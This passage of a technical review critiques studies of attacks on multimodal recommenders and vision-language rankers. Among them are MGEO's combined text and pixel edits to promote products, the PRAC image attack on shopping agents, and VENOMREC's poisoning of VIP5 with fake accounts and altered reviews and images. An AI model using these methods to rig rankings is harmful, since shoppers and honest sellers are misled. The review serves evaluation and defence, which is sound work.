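|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBPR, Baby | 5.03% | 4.84% | 4.76% | 5.4% |
| MMGCN, Baby | 4.13% | 3.44% | 3.41% | 17.4% |
| VBPR, Sports | 5.86% | 5.10% | 5.08% | 13.3% |
| MMGCN, Sports | 3.85% | 3.13% | 3.17% | 17.7% |
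| VBPR, Clothing | 3.84% | 3.43% | 3.33% | 13.3% |
| MMGCN, Clothing | 2.39% | 2.21% | 2.21% | 7.5% |

Xian and colleagues are right that coordination adds little to the loss in recall, nearly all of which comes from adversarial training itself. They call the resulting performance "acceptable" in the abstract, but recall falls by more than an eighth in four of the six cases. For VBPR on sports goods, about 280 of the 35,598 users no longer get the hidden item in their top ten.

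Even the smallest loss is large compared with what image and text features contribute. Pomo and colleagues found that these features improved recall on baby products by about 7% over a method without them. The two studies use different setups, but a 5.4% loss would cancel most of such an improvement. The platform bears this loss every day, while the benefit depends on how often sellers attack. For items that already have interactions, the platform could instead stop merchants from changing the pictures, which Liu and Larson mention as a simple precaution. This would also block honest corrections and would not protect new items.

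### UAT-MC against edits a creator can make

Xian and colleagues alter the features computed from an item's pictures and words, whereas a seller uploads the pictures and words themselves. In *Beyond Covers and Titles*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested UAT-MC with changes that a person could make to a short video's cover and title, such as adding a caption, a sticker or extra hashtags. Their automated attack, REAP, tries up to 200 versions of an edit and keeps the one that ranks best after simulated video compression, resizing and cropping. It needs rankings for a sample of users but no gradients.

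The table covers new videos from MicroLens-100K, a dataset of 19,738 videos. Rank gain is the average rise through the catalogue in percentile points, so moving past 30% of all videos counts as 30. Reach is the share of targeted users who have the video in their top 500.

| Training | NDCG@10 | Recall@100, new videos | Rank gain | Reach before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.0475 | 11.33% | 29.2 | 1.6% to 12.8% |
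| AMR | 0.0304 | 14.85% | 2.4 | 1.5% to 1.7% |
| UAT-MC | 0.0413 | 14.18% | 16.5 | 1.1% to 3.4% |
| Training on real edits | 0.0409 | 11.35% | 16.4 | 1.5% to 3.7% |

UAT-MC removed less than half of the average rank gain, far less than Xian and colleagues measured in most of their experiments. Wang and colleagues explain that real edits change the features much more than the training budget allows. Recommendation quality collapsed with budgets above the one they used, so the model couldn't train on changes as large as those from real edits.

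The result looks better when measured by exposure, because the increase in reach fell from 11.2 percentage points to 2.3. NDCG@10 fell by 13.1%, but recall for new videos rose by a quarter. A model that used only video frames, with any text masked, had even higher recall for new videos, at 16.97%. Covers and titles apparently make the recommender less accurate on videos without a viewing history, so training it to depend on them less can be useful even without an attacker.

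AMR did much better here than in Liu and Larson's test, perhaps because this version disturbs the cover and title features directly. But its NDCG@10 fell by 36%.

Wang and colleagues also report that UAT-MC and AMR gave no protection against captions with new keywords and fonts. The attack gained 19.5 and 18.9 points against them, compared with 17.9 against the undefended model. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where AMR held the gain to 2.4 points, because neither method trains on captions and new ones should be no harder to defend against. The test may have used versions that the researchers trained on another model with a smaller budget, which hardly reduced the ordinary attack either.

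The study compared separate and joint edits in a pilot with about 40 edits per video. Adding text to the cover and adding hashtags to the title each raised a video by 15 to 20 points, and doing both raised it by about 30. The joint effect was no larger than the sum of the separate ones, but testing only one modality would have shown just half to two-thirds of it. Masking all text on the cover, which defends one modality, reduced the gain only from 33.2 to 29.6 points because the attacker could still use the title.

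Real edits also survive processing better than invisible pixel changes. Simulated compression, resizing and cropping cut the reach of a pixel attack with full knowledge of the model from 91.5% of users to 0.6%. Liu and Larson had found JPEG compression a poor defence, but they didn't combine it with resizing and cropping, and they counted the defence as successful only if exposure fell back to its original level. INSA's figures may therefore overstate the danger on platforms that process every upload heavily.

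Wang and colleagues propose their own defence, so they have an interest in showing the limits of other defences. Theirs ranks new videos by their footage and lets the cover and title change a score only by a small fixed amount. In the strictest setting they tested that still used the cover and title, it cut REAP's gain to 5.4 points and lowered NDCG@10 by less than 4%. The rucksack's listing has no equivalent of the footage, because the seller supplies both the photograph and the text. Buyers' photographs could provide independent evidence, unless the attacker also controls some of the accounts that post them.

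## Promoting one product in a vision-language ranker: the MGEO study

Whereas Xian and colleagues tested image and text changes only in combination, Du, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Generative Engine Optimization*, measured them separately and together. They altered the words and pixels of a listing, not the features computed from them. Their attack, MGEO, is named after generative engine optimisation, the practice of editing one's own content so that a search service built on a language model shows it more prominently.

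In the January 2026 version of the paper, the joint attack raised products in the ranking by slightly more than the sum of the separate text and image effects, and Du and colleagues conclude that the modalities reinforce each other. Their data show fairly clearly that changing both text and image works better than changing one, but the evidence for reinforcement is weak.

### Ten products in one prompt

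Du and colleagues collected Amazon product pages in ten categories, such as baby strollers, juice and yoga mats, with 10 to 15 products in each. The ranker is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a publicly downloadable VLM with seven billion parameters. Its prompt contains ten product images, then the ten names and descriptions, then a request to rank the products from most to least recommended. The model outputs a numbered list, usually with a reason for each position.

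Most of the recommenders in earlier sections compute an embedding for each product separately. The vision-language ranker processes all ten listings in one prompt, and its representation of each part of the prompt depends on the parts before it. One altered photograph can therefore affect how the model processes every later description, including those of competing products.

If the canvas rucksack were one of the ten products, its seller could add text to the end of its description and change the pixels of its photograph. The description also includes the brand and price, but the attack doesn't change them, so the study doesn't test changes to metadata. The attacker has white-box access to the model and knows the exact request and the other nine listings.

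### Taking turns between words and pixels

The text half of the attack adapts StealthRank, a 2025 method for rankers that use only text. To make gradual changes possible, the attack gives every possible word at each place in the added text an adjustable score. It starts from the model's own continuation of the product description, adjusts the scores by gradient, and finally picks the highest-scoring word for each place. Three terms guide the adjustment:

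- The ranking term rewards text that makes the model more likely to put the target first.
- The fluency term keeps the text natural and consistent with the original description.
- A penalty discourages obvious promotional words such as "top" and "recommend".

For the image, the attack changes the pixels to minimise

$$L_{image} = L_{target} + \lambda_s \sum_{i,j}\left[(\delta_{i+1,j}-\delta_{i,j})^2 + (\delta_{i,j+1}-\delta_{i,j})^2\right] + \lambda_m \sum_{i,j,c} w_{i,j}\,|\delta_{i,j,c}|$$

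Here $\delta_{i,j,c}$ is the change to colour channel $c$ of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$. The first term, $L_{target}$, is low when the model gives a high probability to a ranking that starts with the target product. The second, the smoothness term, penalises differences between the changes to neighbouring pixels. The third, the magnitude term, penalises the total change, with larger weights $w$ on the product than on the background.

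The magnitude term gives the same penalty to brightening a whole patch by four levels as to alternately brightening and darkening its pixels by four levels. The smoothness term penalises only the alternating pattern, because the changes to neighbouring pixels differ by eight levels. Unlike the PGD attacks described earlier, this attack has no fixed limit on how far a pixel may change, though the penalties discourage large changes.

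The joint attack improves the text for a number of steps while the image stays fixed, then improves the image with the new text in place. It repeats this for several rounds, so it can adjust the text and image to each other's latest version.

For comparison, Du and colleagues imitated a seller who uses ordinary AI tools. GPT-4o-mini wrote an addition to the description and GPT-Image-1-mini edited the photograph, without any feedback from the ranker.

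### Half of the largest possible rise

Each product in a list was the target in turn, while the others stayed unaltered. A negative change in rank means the product moved up. The starting ranks in a list of ten average 5.5, so an attack that always moved the target to first place would change its rank by −4.5 on average.

| Edit | Average rank change | Average final rank | Share of the largest possible rise |
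|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted polishing | −0.30 | 5.20 | 7% |
| Text only | −0.73 | 4.77 | 16% |
| Image only | −1.30 | 4.20 | 29% |
| Text and image | −2.25 | 3.25 | 50% |

Du and colleagues mistakenly describe −4.5 as the expected change under random promotion. Moving each target to a random place would give an average change of zero. They also don't report how often a product reached first place, which would matter more to a seller than the average change, since many shoppers look only at the top of a list.

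The MGEO researchers conclude from the poor result for polishing that better content does little unless someone optimises it for the ranker. *GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of editing descriptions for text-only rankers and found larger effects from ordinary rewriting. It measured normalised rank gain, the number of places a product gained divided by the most it could gain in a list of that length.

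When GPT-4o-mini rewrote whole descriptions in a combination of persuasive styles, the gain was 0.125, or about 1.1 places in a list of ten. The polishing in the MGEO study gained 0.033 on the same scale. The rankers and products differ, and a text-only ranker ranks on the description alone. Even so, the smaller gain may reflect the MGEO study's way of polishing a listing more than the effect of polishing in general.

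### An excess of 0.22 ranks

The average rises from the text and image attacks alone add up to 2.03 places. The joint attack achieved 2.25, which is 0.22 places, or about 11%, more than that sum. Du and colleagues give no measure of uncertainty for these averages, but their results by category allow a rough estimate. The last column below subtracts the two separate rises from the joint one.

| Category | Text only | Image only | Joint | Joint rise beyond the sum |
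|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby strollers | −0.4 | −1.3 | −3.9 | 2.2 |
| Basketballs | −1.7 | −0.4 | −2.1 | 0 |
| Chips | −0.9 | −1.4 | −1.9 | −0.4 |
| Desk lamps | −2.2 | −1.3 | −1.4 | −2.1 |
| Juice | −0.4 | −2.1 | −3.4 | 0.9 |
| Keyboards | +0.4 | −0.6 | −1.7 | 1.5 |
| Lipsticks | −0.4 | −2.1 | −2.2 | −0.3 |
| Mops | −0.7 | −1.2 | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| Non-stick pans | −0.6 | −1.2 | −2.6 | 0.8 |
| Yoga mats | −0.4 | −1.4 | −1.8 | 0 |

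The joint effect exceeds the sum in four categories, equals it in two and falls short in four. Without the baby strollers, the average excess is exactly zero. If the ten categories are independent samples, the standard error is about 0.38 places and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 1.1. Categories are a safer unit than products because products in one list share competitors. Nimase and colleagues resample whole lists for this reason.

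The evidence that the joint attack outperforms the image-only attack is much stronger. The joint attack does better in all ten categories, by an average of 0.95 places, with an interval of about 0.4 to 1.5. A tester who altered only images would therefore have underestimated this attacker, whether or not the two modalities reinforce each other.

The desk lamp results also indicate how noisy the figures are. Changing the text alone raised the lamps by 2.2 places, but changing both text and image raised them by only 1.4. An ideal joint attack could never do worse than the text attack, because the attacker can always leave the photograph unchanged. The shortfall of 0.8 places must come from an imperfect search or from chance, and it is nearly four times the average excess.

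Ranks are also an awkward scale for this question. Suppose the rucksack starts third and either edit alone would move it to first. The separate gains add up to four places, but the joint attack can gain only two, so it seems to fall short of that sum.

The opposite can happen when several competitors score just above the rucksack. Neither edit alone may be enough to pass them, while the two together pass them all, as with the cut-off in the earlier two-dimensional example. A more informative test would compare the probability that the model gives to a ranking with the target first, with neither edit, with each one alone and with both. The attack already calculates this probability.

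Two experiments would help test whether the alternation itself matters. The first would combine the text from the text-only attack with the image from the image-only attack, without adapting either to the other. If this also raised products by about 2.25 places, coordination would add nothing. The second would give every attack the same total number of optimisation steps. Du and colleagues don't report the step counts, so the joint attack may have had longer to search.

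### Stronger attacks leave more visible damage

Du and colleagues also varied the weights of the two image penalties. The joint attack in the main results uses the standard setting, with both weights at 5.

| Penalties on the image | Average rank change |
|---|---|
| Both, at double the standard weight | −1.53 |
| Both, at the standard weight | −2.25 |
| Magnitude only | −2.31 |
| Smoothness only | −2.72 |
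| Neither | −2.29 |

Doubling both penalties reduced the attack's effect by almost a third. Removing the smoothness term made hardly any difference. Removing the magnitude term strengthened the attack by about half a place in the ranking but left conspicuous distortions. The magnitude term is therefore mainly responsible for keeping the changes hard to see.

The attack without either penalty was not the strongest, although it should have been. Du and colleagues suggest that it fitted too closely to an answer that begins with the number 1 and the product's name. In the test, the model sometimes wrote an introductory sentence first, and the attack failed. This explanation is plausible, and it suggests that a small change in how the ranker starts its answer could disrupt the attack.

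Some products were much harder to promote than others. One product pictured in the paper rose from eighth to sixth place in all four settings with a penalty. It reached first place only without a penalty, when its image was most damaged. Another went from last to first, but with artefacts that any shopper would notice. Du and colleagues count this as a failure because a moderator could easily spot them. They don't report how many products needed such visible changes, so it is unclear how large the average rise would be among images that still look normal. They also didn't ask people whether they could see the changes.

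The text can look odd too. The published example for a child's basketball is missing words and has incoherent sentences, although the ball rose from third place to first. GPT-4o-mini's version reads much better but didn't change the ball's rank.

### One prompt and full access

A seller on a real marketplace wouldn't know the platform's model, its prompt or which nine products will appear beside theirs. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic attacker would have to develop the attack on a public surrogate model. But they tested every attack on the model they had used to create it, so the study provides no evidence that MGEO works against an unknown ranker.

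Nimase and colleagues, two of whom also worked on MGEO, show how much the evaluation setup can change the measured effect. They took text that StealthRank had produced for Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on that model in two ways, with the same weights each time. The normalised rank gain was 0.25 with StealthRank's own evaluation script, but 0.05 with a different prompt and product format and the median taken over ten random product orders.

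Several things changed at once, so it isn't clear which one caused the drop. MGEO's joint result also happens to be 0.25 on this scale. The benchmark includes no image attacks, and altered pixels may remain effective under a new prompt more or less often than altered words.

One of Du and colleagues' examples suggests that ranks can shift a good deal for reasons other than the attack's objective. After they altered the listing for a set of mop pads, it rose from ninth place to fourth. In the same test, a competing mop with an unaltered listing also rose five places, from sixth to first. Both descriptions mention keeping clean and dirty water separate, so the altered listing may have made the model give that feature more weight. It would help to know how far ranks move after a harmless edit, such as random noise of the same size or a neutral extra sentence.

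The MGEO dataset is also small, with between 100 and 150 products. *E-GEO* (2025), a text-only study of lists of ten, averages rank changes over 2,000 test pairs. *E-GEO* also argues that a seller can query a language model directly as a simplified stand-in for a hidden shopping engine. The lack of access may therefore hinder text attacks less than it seems to.

Attacks of that kind can be much stronger than the text part of MGEO. The best method in *GEO-Bench* submits trial edits to the ranker and builds on the ones that rank well. On Llama-3.1-8B, it achieved a gain of 0.179. StealthRank achieved 0.031 when it was optimised using the model's weights but tested with an unfamiliar prompt.

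Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report even larger effects on versions of GPT-4o, Gemini, Claude and Grok with search in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*. Without access to the models' internals, they moved the chosen product to first place in 80.3% of cases by adding text to the content the models retrieved. In *GEO-Bench*, the best method moved only 24% of targets to first place, and no method had a gain above 0.099 on GPT-4o-mini. The two studies use different products and procedures, so the gap doesn't show which attack is better. But both give reason not to treat MGEO's 0.73 places as the most that text alone can achieve.

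Du and colleagues claim that their attack doesn't trigger conventional content filters, but they didn't test it against any filter or other defence. In *GEO-Bench*, a language model asked to spot manipulative descriptions flagged every StealthRank text, at a setting where it also flagged 6% of unaltered descriptions. If a similar check caught MGEO's text, the attacker would be left with only the altered image, which was designed to work with that text. Compression and resizing might also weaken the image's effect, as they weakened the pixel attack on video covers described earlier.

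### How much the choice of model matters

MGEO covers only Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and another VLM could respond quite differently. *Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models* (Paredes La Torre, 2026) tests the same model and LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an older open model, as shopping agents. Each agent received screenshots of a mock shop and an instruction, such as to buy a sweater, and chose what to click. The attacks changed one product's photograph by up to 16 of the 255 brightness levels. The table shows how often the agent bought the right item in 630 trials.

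| Photograph | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 90.2% | 98.3% |
| Repeated gradient steps (BIM) | 47.4% | 93.5% |
| The same from a random start (PGD) | 46.2% | 92.3% |
| Attack on CLIP encoders | 33.1% | 84.5% |

The models differ by far more than the confidence intervals, which are at most 4 points either way. The attack in the last row pushes the photograph's embedding away from the original in four CLIP encoders, and part of the gap in that row arises because LLaVA-v1.5 uses one of them.

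Paredes La Torre defines attack success as the share of trials in which the altered photograph redirects the agent to the chosen wrong product. But the published rates equal 100% minus the rate of correct purchases, so they count every failure to buy the right item. The rate for the CLIP attack on LLaVA is 66.9%, but LLaVA already bought the wrong item in 9.8% of trials with unaltered photographs. The attack therefore raised the failure rate by 57.1 percentage points for LLaVA and 13.8 for Qwen.

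A wrong purchase also doesn't necessarily mean that the attack promoted the product in the altered photograph. In one demonstration, the agent was supposed to buy trousers but chose a golf bag, although the altered photograph showed a sweatshirt. The experiment mainly measures how easily someone can confuse the agent, so Qwen's good result doesn't conflict with its vulnerability to MGEO.

A better image attack can also change the picture. Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, tested newer models in a mock shop with five products on the screen. Their attack, PRAC, doesn't optimise the agent's answer directly. It changes the target's photograph to increase

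$$\log \frac{\text{attention on the target's photograph}}{\text{attention on the whole screenshot}}$$

averaged over the parts of the model and of its answer that rely most on the image. The attacker can't choose where the photograph will appear or what will appear beside it, so the optimisation covers all five positions and a changing set of competitors. No pixel may change by more than 8 levels, half the limit in Paredes La Torre's experiments.

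The table shows how often the agent chose the target in one of the settings where it writes out its reasoning before clicking. Choosing at random would give 20%.

| Model | Unaltered photograph | Direct attack on the model's output | PRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 19.5% | 60.2% | 93.3% |
| GLM-4.6V | 21.9% | 62.4% | 82.5% |
| Kimi-VL | 20.2% | 78.7% | 97.7% |
| EvoCUA | 21.6% | 59.4% | 75.4% |

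Qwen3-VL is the successor to the model that resisted Paredes La Torre's attacks so well, so a platform can't assume a model is robust just because an earlier one in its family was. The models' relative vulnerability also depends on the attack. EvoCUA and Qwen3-VL are almost equally vulnerable to the direct attack, but PRAC affects Qwen3-VL much more than EvoCUA.

The image part of MGEO's attack resembles the direct attack, because it also optimises the model's output. An approach like PRAC might therefore raise products by more than 1.30 places, although choosing one of five products and ranking ten are different tasks. Changing the text as well could add very little against a model like Kimi-VL, where changing the image alone succeeds almost every time. The benefit of a joint attack depends on how strong the separate attacks are, and MGEO may have combined two fairly weak ones.

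PRAC requires the weights of an open model, but Seip and Hein found that the altered photographs also worked on fine-tuned versions of that model. A platform that adapts a public VLM to its own catalogue may therefore be vulnerable even if it keeps the adapted model private.

### From mock shops to live marketplaces

The shopping app Taobao already uses a ranker of this general kind, described in *Pailitao-MMSearch* (2026). A user uploads a picture, and the system recommends products with a similar style or function. The ranker takes the picture and a set of candidate products, predicts how likely the user is to click on each, and produces a ranking. In the part of the app where Taobao introduced it, the value of goods sold rose by 9.94% and the number of transactions by 4.47%.

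Those gains show why a marketplace would want such a ranker and how much money can depend on its ranking, but not whether sellers have tried to manipulate it. The ranker also differs from the one in the MGEO study because the company trained it on shopping data and the shopper supplies a picture. An attack would have to transfer to a privately trained model and work for many different pictures from shoppers.

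The attack experiments in this section used mock shops or collected product data, except those of Jin and colleagues, who tested commercial models, but on a benchmark built from Amazon search results. The experiments show that certain edits can change a ranking, but they don't measure how often sellers make such edits.

A marketplace could look for manipulation by comparing each product's rank before and after an edit to its listing. Price changes, new reviews and seasonal demand also affect rank, so the marketplace would need a comparison group of similar listings that nobody edited. It could also run the old and new versions of a listing through the same ranker, with the same competitors in several random orders. If an edit that a person can hardly see moves the product up several places every time, the edit is worth investigating, although an honest seller may have caused the rise by accident.

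## Poisoning the training data in both modalities: the VENOMREC study

Du and colleagues altered the listing that an already trained model ranks. In VENOMREC, which Guan and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, the attacker instead plants altered reviews and pictures in the recommender's training data. Guan and colleagues argue that an unaltered modality limits what an attacker can achieve through the other one, but that coordinated changes to both let the attacker exploit the agreement between them. In their main experiments on Amazon data, the promoted item reached the top 20 for 73% of users on average.

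The attack works well in these tests, but on the one dataset where Guan and colleagues measured its parts separately, coordination accounts for only about a quarter of its lead over the best competing attack. The 73% figure probably comes from ranking short lists of products, not a whole catalogue.

### What agreement between modalities could do

As the rucksack example showed, a plain average already limits an attack on one modality, whether or not the system checks that the two agree. Guan and colleagues also claim that a multimodal model discounts a signal that appears in only one modality and strengthens one that appears in both. Two coordinated edits should then achieve more than two equally large edits made separately. A plain average wouldn't produce this effect, because edits that each move as far as possible towards the same point already give the attacker the best possible average.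 The extra gain would have to come from nonlinear parts of the model, such as attention between words and image, or from a ranking cut-off that only the larger shift crosses.

### Choosing a region and moving towards it

The attack begins by choosing a destination, a stage Guan and colleagues call Exposure Alignment. The attacker takes a public bestseller list and keeps the items in the target's category. A surrogate model built from CLIP and T5 turns each bestseller's text $t_j$ and image $v_j$ into a fused embedding $\phi(t_j, v_j)$. The destination $z^*$ is the average of these embeddings over the set of bestsellers $H$, rescaled to length 1, and the attacker tries to minimise the loss $L$:

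$$z^* = \mathrm{Norm}\left(\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{j \in H} \phi(t_j, v_j)\right), \qquad L = 1 - \cos(\phi(\tilde{t}, \tilde{v}), z^*)$$

Here $\tilde{t}$ and $\tilde{v}$ are the altered text and image. Suppose two best-selling rucksacks have the fused vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Their average is (0.9, 0.3), or (0.949, 0.316) after rescaling to unit length. The canvas rucksack, at (0.447, 0.894), has a cosine similarity of 0.707 to this point, so its loss is 0.293.

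This stage assumes that bestsellers share content that makes a recommender favour them. Their exposure might instead come from their price or long purchase records. Repeating the attack with the average of randomly chosen items from the same category would show whether the popularity of the chosen items matters, but the ablation doesn't include this comparison.

In the next stage, Cross-modal Interactive Perturbation, the attacker alters the image and text in turn. They use the surrogate's attention to select the words that attend most to the image and the image patches that the words attend to most. They try shifting the features of those patches in several directions, within a fixed budget, and use the direction that brings the fused embedding closest to $z^*$. They then replace the selected words with substitutes that bring the embedding closer still, rejecting any that read badly or no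 longer fit the image. After each round, they recalculate the attention and select words and patches again. They stop when the embedding is close enough to $z^*$ or they reach the maximum number of rounds.

Finally, the attacker adds the target, with its altered content, to the purchase histories of the accounts they control. According to the ablation, these histories place the target alongside the bestsellers. This placement is one of the most effective parts of the attack, but the description of the method hardly mentions it.

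The image step changes patch features rather than pixels, so a real attacker would still have to find a photograph that produces those features, as in the UAT-MC study.

### VIP5 and 39 accounts

The main target of the attack is VIP5, a recommender that answers requests by generating text. Geng, Tan and colleagues (2023) built it on T5-small, a small language model. A frozen CLIP encoder turns each photograph into a single vector, and a small network turns that vector into two image tokens. The language model processes these tokens like words, next to the item's text or number. The language model is also frozen, so training changes only the small network and some small added layers called adapters.

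VIP5 therefore combines text and images differently from the surrogate. Its language model receives the whole photograph as two tokens, not as individual patches, so it can't link particular words to particular patches. The attack may still transfer because both models use CLIP and T5, but the surrogate's attention is at best a rough guide to what happens inside VIP5.

It is also unclear how the altered reviews influence the recommendations. Guan and colleagues describe an input that includes each item's text description. But of the eight prompt templates Geng and colleagues used for choosing items for a user, only two explicitly include a title and none includes a review. Reviews do appear when VIP5 is trained to explain its recommendations, so the altered words may have an effect through that task, or Guan and colleagues may have changed the prompts.

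The experiments use Amazon data on clothing, sports goods and toys. The attacker controls 0.1% of the users, about 39 of the 39,387 accounts on Clothing, and promotes items that few people have bought. This is a large attack relative to a single product, since the average Clothing item has 12 reviews. If a target with five genuine purchases also appears in the histories of all 39 accounts, the attacker supplies 89% of its recorded purchases.

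Exposure depends heavily on the number of accounts. With 0.05% of Clothing users (about 20 accounts), the target reached the top five for roughly 3% of users. That share rose to 11.6% with 0.1% of users and to 85.4% with 0.7% (about 276 accounts). More accounts add both purchase histories and altered content, so this trend doesn't show which of the two matters more.

### A lead of 52 points over weak competitors

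The table shows the exposure rates for VENOMREC and, in the last column, for the best of ten competing attacks on each dataset.

| Dataset | ER@5 | ER@10 | ER@20 | Best competing ER@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 11.6% | 26.0% | 71.7% | 13.3% |
| Sports | 8.5% | 17.5% | 58.4% | 16.5% |
| Toys | 40.7% | 62.3% | 86.7% | 32.0% |

These figures are for what Guan and colleagues call the few-shot setting. Averaging them with the figures from a zero-shot setting gives the headline mean ER@20 of 0.73 and a lead of 0.52 over the best competitor. Of the Clothing users with the target in their top 20, nearly two-thirds had it in places 11 to 20, which many shoppers would never scroll down to.

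The zero-shot results are slightly higher on Clothing, at 73.2%. Guan and colleagues suggest that the model relies more on content when it lacks a user's purchase history. But in Geng and colleagues' experiments, "zero-shot" only means that the wording of the request didn't appear in training. If it means the same here, users have the same histories in both settings, and the two results are close to repeated measurements of one model.

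The competing attacks are weak for this purpose. The strongest on Clothing was RandomAttack, which inserts the target at random places in the fake histories and changes no content. The four text attacks include swapping in synonyms, misspelling words and adding punctuation, and none is designed to make an item resemble a bestseller. INSA and EXPA, the image attacks from Liu and Larson's study, are designed to promote an item, but they don't change the text.

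The only multimodal competitor is Shadowcast, which reached 4.7% on Clothing. *Shadowcast* (2024) poisons general vision-language models with matching pairs of images and text so that the models give misleading answers to ordinary questions. It wasn't meant to promote products. Guan and colleagues also describe their version as generating adversarial images, so it may hardly use the text.

*AUV-Fusion* (Ling, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had already combined user interactions with image changes to attack recommenders that use pictures. Comparing VENOMREC with this kind of attack would have been a stronger test of whether its lead depends on the text and its coordination with the image, or mainly on combining fake histories with altered content.

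### What each part contributes on Clothing

Guan and colleagues added the parts of VENOMREC one at a time on the Clothing data. The last column gives the zero-shot results.

| Version | ER@5 | ER@10 | ER@20 | ER@20, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected interactions alone | 1.4% | 3.3% | 26.7% | 29.0% |
| With image changes | 3.5% | 8.8% | 41.7% | 42.2% |
| With image and independent text changes | 7.2% | 16.5% | 56.2% | 58.8% |
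| With coordinated image and text changes | 11.6% | 26.0% | 71.7% | 73.2% |

VENOMREC's fake interaction histories alone, without any altered images or text, reached twice as many users as the best competing attack. Its 58.4-point lead on Clothing consists of 13.4 points from better fake histories, 15.0 from image changes, 14.4 from text changes and 15.5 from coordination. The cross-modal effect is therefore closer to 15 points than to the full lead.

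A gain of 15 points is still substantial, since it would put the target in the top 20 for about 6,100 more of the 39,387 Clothing users. In the top five, which matters more to a seller, coordination added 4.4 points.

The evidence for the "semantic anchor" is weaker. If the unaltered text had been keeping the item's ranking down, changing the text as well should have added more than changing the image alone. In the top 20, changing the image added 15.0 points and then changing the text added 14.4. The text change added more than the image change in the top ten (7.7 points after 5.5) and in the zero-shot top 20 (16.6 after 13.2). These results fit some anchoring, but they also fit a text attack that is slightly stronger than the image attack. Testing text changes alone would have helped to tell these explanations apart, but Guan and colleagues didn't do this.

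Unlike the independent version, the coordination step also uses attention to choose which words and patches to edit, and it repeats the search for several rounds. Some of the 15.5 points may therefore come from choosing better places to edit or from searching longer, rather than from coordination itself. A fair comparison would give the independent version the same number of rounds and the same method of choosing where to edit.

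A more direct test would keep the edits equally large but make them disagree, for example by moving the image towards one group of bestsellers and the text towards another. If the attack is strong because the edits agree, exposure should be much lower than when both edits move towards the same group.

Guan and colleagues measured whether image and text move the same way by calculating the cosine between the changes in their embeddings, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. The cosine was 0.046 on Clothing, 0.084 on Sports and 0.0003 on Toys, where the attack reached the most users. All three values are close to a right angle, although Guan and colleagues present them as evidence of coordinated movement. Two random directions in a space of 512 dimensions, the size of T5-small's internal vectors, typically have a cosine about 0.04 above or below zero.

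This is compatible with the attack's design, because two changes at right angles can both bring the fused embedding closer to the bestsellers. But it means that almost all the evidence for coordination comes from the last row of the ablation, from one dataset.

The same table shows how much a tester could miss by altering only one modality. With these fake histories, altering only the images would have produced a result of 41.7%, 30 points below the full attack. Roughly half of that gap comes from leaving the text unaltered and half from the lack of coordination.

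### How many products the model ranks

An ER@20 of 71.7% means something very different if the model ranked 100 products than if it ranked a catalogue of 23,033. Guan and colleagues don't state the number of candidates in the main text or the appendix, but the accuracy of the unattacked model is a strong clue.

On Clothing, Guan and colleagues' clean model placed the item a user actually chose in the top ten 22.3% of the time. They probably had it pick from lists of 100 candidates, because Geng and colleagues reported similar rates for VIP5 on that task, 19.9% and 22.9% depending on the prompt. When VIP5 predicted the next purchase without such a list, its rates were only 6.3% and 6.0%.

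In that case, either they must also have added the target to the lists, or the model must have generated it when it wasn't listed. A list of 100 products drawn at random from the Clothing catalogue would contain the target for only 0.4% of users, so exposure could hardly reach 71.7% otherwise.

If every list contains the target, a random order would put it in the top 20 for 20% of users, the top ten for 10% and the top five for 5%. On Clothing, all ten competing attacks fall below the 20% expected by chance for the top 20, and the injected interactions alone exceed it only slightly. VENOMREC's 11.6% in the top five is about twice the chance level. Without an attack, exposure is zero. This could mean that the clean model ranks the target near the bottom for almost all users, or that the lists in the clean test didn't include it.

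An item reaches the top 20 much more easily when the list of candidates is short. In the table, the other 99 candidates are assumed to be a random sample of the Clothing catalogue.

| Share of the catalogue that scores above the target | Place in the full catalogue | Chance of a top-20 place in a list of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 231 | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 2,304 | 99.8% |
| 20% | 4,607 | 48% |
| 30% | 6,911 | 1% |

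An item ranked 2,304th would appear in nearly every top 20 in such a test, but no shopper would find it by browsing the full ranking. To enter the top 20 of the whole catalogue, it would have to outscore 99.9% of the products. The attack might achieve that for some users, but the published figures don't show how many.

Researchers have studied how short lists affect accuracy scores, but not how they affect the exposure of an attacker's item. *Revisiting Alternative Experimental Settings for Evaluating Top-N Item Recommendation Algorithms* (2020) found that small samples can change which recommender appears best and that larger samples agree better with the full ranking. *A Case Study on Sampling Strategies for Evaluating Neural Sequential Item Recommendation* (2021) reached a similar conclusion for models that predict the next purchase, even when popular items were more likely to be sampled.

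Full rankings can penalize a recommender for suggesting a good item that the user never came across, because the data record only some of the items a user would like. The results in *Candidate Set Sampling for Evaluating Top-N Recommendation* (2023) suggest that sampling can therefore give a better estimate of accuracy. This matters little when measuring exposure, because finding a target's place in the full ranking doesn't require knowing what users would have liked.

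A list of 100 random products also differs from the shortlist in a two-stage system like Alibaba's, where the target would first have to get onto the shortlist and would then face stronger competitors. Reporting the target's place in the full ranking, or its exposure in lists of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 products, would show how much of VENOMREC's effect remains when the target competes with more products.

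### A larger model, DiffMM and short videos

The appendix reports results for a version of VIP5 built on T5-base, a larger language model. VENOMREC still did best on all three datasets, but by a much smaller margin.

| Dataset | VENOMREC, ER@20 | Best competing attack, ER@20 |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 48.5% | 28.6% (BERT-Attack, text only) |
| Sports | 55.8% | 38.2% (Shadowcast) |
| Toys | 96.5% | 95.4% (RandomAttack) |

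On Toys, inserting the target at random places in fake histories worked almost as well as the full VENOMREC attack. VENOMREC's average lead across the datasets fell from 52 points with T5-small to 13 with T5-base. Guan and colleagues instead emphasise its 30.9-point lead over Shadowcast on Clothing, although BERT-Attack did better than Shadowcast there.

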